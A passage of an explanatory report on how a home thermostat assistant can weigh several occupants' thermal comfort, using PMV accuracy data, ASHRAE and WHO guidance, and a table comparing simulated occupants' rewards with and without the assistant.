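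Most of this error comes from predicting how warm people feel, rather than whether that feeling bothers them. When Cheung and colleagues put people's sensation votes into the formula, predicted dissatisfaction was within 8 percentage points of observed dissatisfaction for votes from slightly cool to slightly warm. Further from neutral, the formula overstated dissatisfaction by 20 to 36 points. An assistant that asks people how they feel therefore has a much better basis for judging their comfort than one that only calculates the PMV.

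*Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* reports a similar check on 41,977 records from China. Accuracy was 41.2 per cent in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9 per cent in buildings running without heating or cooling. It varied with climate and building type but never exceeded 60 per cent.

### The same person every day

Even when satisfaction is measured perfectly, an office can meet an 80 per cent target and leave one person uncomfortable all the time. Suppose ten people share an office. Nine are comfortable from 20 to 22 °C and the tenth from 24 to 26 °C. At 21 °C, 90 per cent of the occupants are satisfied each day, but the tenth person is always cold. The percentage would be the same if a different person were uncomfortable each day.

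The target is stricter for small groups. With five people or fewer, "more than 80 per cent" means everyone, because four out of five is exactly 80 per cent. Two flatmates would therefore both have to be satisfied if the target were checked by asking them. A designer who only calculated the PMV could approve a room that suits only one of them, because the PMV doesn't account for personal preference.

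Surveys of larger buildings don't need to reach everyone. In an addendum, ASHRAE (2026) sets the minimum number of answers at

n = 96 / (1 + 95/P)

where P is the number of people in the group that the survey is about. A building with 100 occupants needs 50 answers, enough to estimate the satisfied share to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. A group of 20 needs 17. If 14 of those 17 are satisfied, the result is 82 per cent and the building passes, with three people dissatisfied and three who never answered. The same three could be dissatisfied in every survey.

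An addendum by ASHRAE (2026) suggests an optional question asking people whether they usually feel colder or hotter than others. The answers could identify people who would benefit from a personal heating or cooling device, or from a different seat.

### Needs and preferences

A comfortable room can still be bad for someone's health. ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023) covers conditions acceptable to healthy adults, and people can meet its comfort limits in a cold room by dressing warmly. ASHRAE estimates that each extra 0.1 clo (the unit of clothing insulation) lets the room be about 0.8 °C cooler. Someone who feels neutral at 21 °C would feel neutral at about 17 °C after adding 0.5 clo of clothing, but would be breathing colder air.

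In its *Housing and Health Guidelines*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) strongly recommends keeping homes warm enough to protect people from the cold. It gives 18 °C as a safe temperature for the general population during the cold season in temperate and colder countries. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need warmer homes. In two Scottish studies that followed people over time, those in homes heated to less than 18 °C had a greater risk of high blood pressure, and those in homes below 16 °C had a still higher risk.

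WHO says there is moderate evidence that warming a cold house reduces heart and lung disease, but that current evidence cannot establish the exact temperature at which harm begins. CodeBlue's *How Cold Is Too Cold?* (2022) suggests that the healthy minimum may be lower than 18 °C, and that humidity and air movement may also matter. An earlier WHO working group found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C, and WHO used 24 °C as the cut-off when it reviewed the dangers of hot homes.

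An assistant can treat a health minimum as a floor that comes before any aggregation rule. If f_h is the lowest safe temperature for person h, the assistant considers only settings with

T ≥ max f_h

and then applies its rule to those that remain. For Alice and Bob, if both are healthy, a floor of 18 °C changes nothing. They disagree about temperatures between 20 and 24 °C, all of which are safe, so their dispute is about preferences.

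Now suppose that Bob has a lung disease and his doctor advises at least 21 °C, so the assistant treats that temperature as a floor. The sum rule still gives 23 °C and the worst-off rule 22.5 °C. The Nash bargaining result rises from 20.9 to 21 °C, and if Alice has the final say, she can't go below 21 °C. With ninety people like Alice in the room, the sum rule would choose 20.1 °C without the floor and 21 °C with it. The floor stays at 21 °C however many people prefer a cool room and however often they correct the thermostat.

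A floor does little to keep people comfortable in ordinary conditions. In the earlier example of a household that kept the heating low to save money, the assistant settled on 19 °C, which is above WHO's minimum but 3 °C below the range that both occupants found comfortable. A floor that depends on each person's health also gives people a reason to claim an illness, and the assistant would have to handle medical information to check such claims.

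An assistant that enforced a minimum of 18 °C in a badly insulated flat could leave the tenants with a heating bill they can't afford. WHO points out that people on low incomes are more likely to live in cold homes and less able to pay for insulation. Letting the tenants waive the minimum would respect their choice, but one of them might agree only because the other pays for the heating. Asking each person privately and keeping the minimum unless both agree would be safer.

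### Compared with no assistant

Even a safe, comfortable room may be worse for someone than the one they had before the assistant. The two-occupant simulations by Suman and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The table gives each person's mean reward and its standard deviation, which measures how much the reward varied between runs.

| Experiment | Person | Without assistant | With assistant | Change in mean |
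|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 290 ± 3.6 | 289 ± 5.5 | −1 |
| 4 | B | 290 ± 6.6 | 288 ± 7.9 | −2 |
| 5 | A | 286 ± 2.4 | 276 ± 6.6 | −10 |
| 5 | C | 287 ± 7.7 | 288 ± 5.3 | +1 |
| 6 | C | 287 ± 6.2 | 288 ± 3.4 | +1 |
| 6 | C's near copy | 291 ± 6.3 | 292 ± 3.3 | +1 |
| 7 | A | 283 ± 4.1 | 274 ± 5.6 | −9 |
| 7 | D | 284 ± 5.2 | 276 ± 7.1 | −8 |

The assistant passes the no-loss test on time spent adjusting the room in all four experiments. Everyone spent fewer time-steps on it except C in Experiment 6, who spent the same number. The assistant fails the test on reward for A in Experiment 5 and for both people in Experiment 7. The two people's combined reward fell in three of the four pairings.

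Whether these differences could be chance depends on the number of runs as well as the standard deviations. Suman and colleagues repeated the single-occupant experiments 50 times but do not give a number for the pairs. If it was also 50, the standard error of A's loss in Experiment 5 is

√(2.4²/50 + 6.6²/50) ≈ 1

A loss of 10 points is then about ten standard errors, far more than chance would explain. With only five runs, it would still be about three standard errors. The losses in Experiment 7 would also be clear with 50 runs, but the changes of 1 or 2 points in the other rows could easily be due to chance.

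The variation between runs matters to the occupants too. In Experiment 5, A's reward varied almost three times as much with the assistant as without it. In Experiment 6, the variation roughly halved for both people with the assistant. In a poor run, one standard deviation below the mean, C's reward was about 281 without the assistant and 285 with it. C might value that reliability more than the extra point of average reward.

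A's reward falls by only 10 points, or 3.5 per cent, but the loss may not be trivial. For each time-step of an activity spent outside their comfort band, a person loses points equal to the distance of their PMV from zero, so 10 points could mean ten more time-steps at a PMV of 1. The study doesn't break the rewards down, so some or all of the loss could have another cause, such as less rewarding timing of activities.

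Suman and colleagues nevertheless treat A and D's behaviour as normal, because both spent less time adjusting the room and neither switched activities often. Those are reasonable signs to look for, but the simulated people were trying to maximise their reward, and the assistant left both A and D with less reward.

A household can't compare the same winter with and without the assistant, but it could switch the assistant off for randomly chosen weeks and ask each person separately how comfortable they were. Choosing the weeks at random would help to separate the assistant's effect from the weather's, although people might need a few days to get used to each change.

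### Compared with having the assistant to oneself

The sole-user test sets a limit ε on what each person gives up by sharing:

R_i(alone with the assistant) − R_i(sharing the assistant) ≤ ε

If rewards are comparable between the experiments with one and two occupants, performance is acceptable for everyone even when ε is zero. A's reward was 260 when A lived alone with the assistant and between 274 and 289 when A shared it. B's rose from 256 to 288, C's from 197 to 288 and D's from 201 to 276.

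For C and D this is a low bar, because both had done worse alone with the assistant than alone without it. The worse the assistant's design, the easier the test is to pass. A better benchmark would be the result each person would get alone with an assistant that had learned their preferences well, which for Alice would be a room at 20 °C. Alice's and Bob's ideals are 4 °C apart, so 22 °C is acceptable for both if nobody may be more than 2 °C from their own ideal, but no setting is acceptable if the limit is 1.5 °C.

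The even-treatment test ranks the experiments differently. In Experiment 7, A and D lost almost the same amount, while in Experiment 5 A lost 10 points and C gained 1. Experiment 7 therefore looks fairer, although its occupants lost 17 points between them, compared with 9 in Experiment 5. Equal losses can count as fair treatment, as with the controllers that keep fairness records. The averages also don't show how each person fared during a run.

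### When people change their routines

It is not obvious whether A and C were harmed or were cooperating in an ordinary way when they reordered their activities in Experiment 5. The assistant did not cause the reordering. With no assistant, both earned more together than alone. A's reward rose from 253 to 286 and C's from 264 to 287. Few people would call it a harm when flatmates agree to shower at different times, which is the same kind of adjustment.

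But real people care about when they do things, and might not welcome the change. Suppose Bob used to read in the living room every evening and now reads in bed, because the assistant keeps the living room at 20 °C for Alice. This is cooperation if he and Alice agreed on it. But if he left just because he found the living room cold, he has given something up without anyone asking him, and he may not even know that the assistant is the reason.

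It also matters who does the adjusting. Two people share the inconvenience if each moves one activity, but not if one rearranges the whole day around the other. A change that Bob could easily reverse is less worrying than one he could undo only after an argument or weeks of retraining the thermostat.

The assistant's clearest failure of the way-of-life test with two occupants came in the rerun of Experiment 5 with narrower comfort bands, where C switched activities more often with the assistant than without it. In a real home, a researcher could look for such effects by comparing people's routines with the assistant on and off, then asking them about any differences. Asking would be necessary because one person might welcome going to bed an hour earlier, while another might do it to escape a cold room.

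### When no setting passes

If one person is comfortable from 19 to 21 °C and another from 23 to 25 °C, no setting meets a comfort standard for both. Widening both ranges by 1 °C at each end would make 22 °C meet the standard for both, but neither person would feel more comfortable.

The other tests lead to different alternatives. In the table, each person's ideal is the middle of their range. The last column uses the earlier example without an assistant, in which the person who likes it cool corrected the thermostat more readily and was comfortable three-quarters of the time, while the other was comfortable for the remaining quarter.

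| Policy | Both always comfortable | Both always within 2 °C of their ideal | Both comfortable equally often | Neither comfortable less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C every evening | No | No | No | No |
| 22 °C every evening | No | Yes | Yes (never) | No |
| 20 and 24 °C on alternate evenings | No | No | Yes (half the time) | No |
| 20 °C on three evenings in four, 24 °C on the fourth | No | No | No | Yes |

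Only the last policy passes the no-loss test, because it preserves the advantage of the person who corrected the thermostat more often. Equal turns would reduce that advantage. That person might still accept equal turns in return for no longer having to make corrections, but the assistant can't assume so.

The assistant should check that a conflict exists before announcing it. If its estimates of the two people's limits, 21 and 23 °C, are each wrong by 1 °C, both might be comfortable at 22 °C. Asking them is a better check than another calculation, because the PMV has predicted individuals' comfort poorly.

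If the ranges really don't overlap, the assistant can report that. ASHRAE Standard 55 requires designers to state when a building will not provide satisfactory comfort for some occupants and to identify them. A home assistant could similarly tell both occupants that no temperature suits them both and that 22 °C would leave each 1 °C outside their range.

The assistant can then ask which of the policies they would prefer, or whether one of them would dress differently. Adding about 0.25 clo of clothing, roughly a thin jumper, closes a gap of 2 °C, according to ASHRAE's figures. That is an easy solution if the person who likes warmth is happy to wear one every evening. If not, the assistant could suggest a heated chair or another personal device, and the two would have to agree on who pays for it.

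The assistant still has to set a temperature while the two people decide. It could choose one above any minimum set for health and tell them both that the setting is provisional. Whoever likes that setting has little reason to reply, so it should expire after a week or so.
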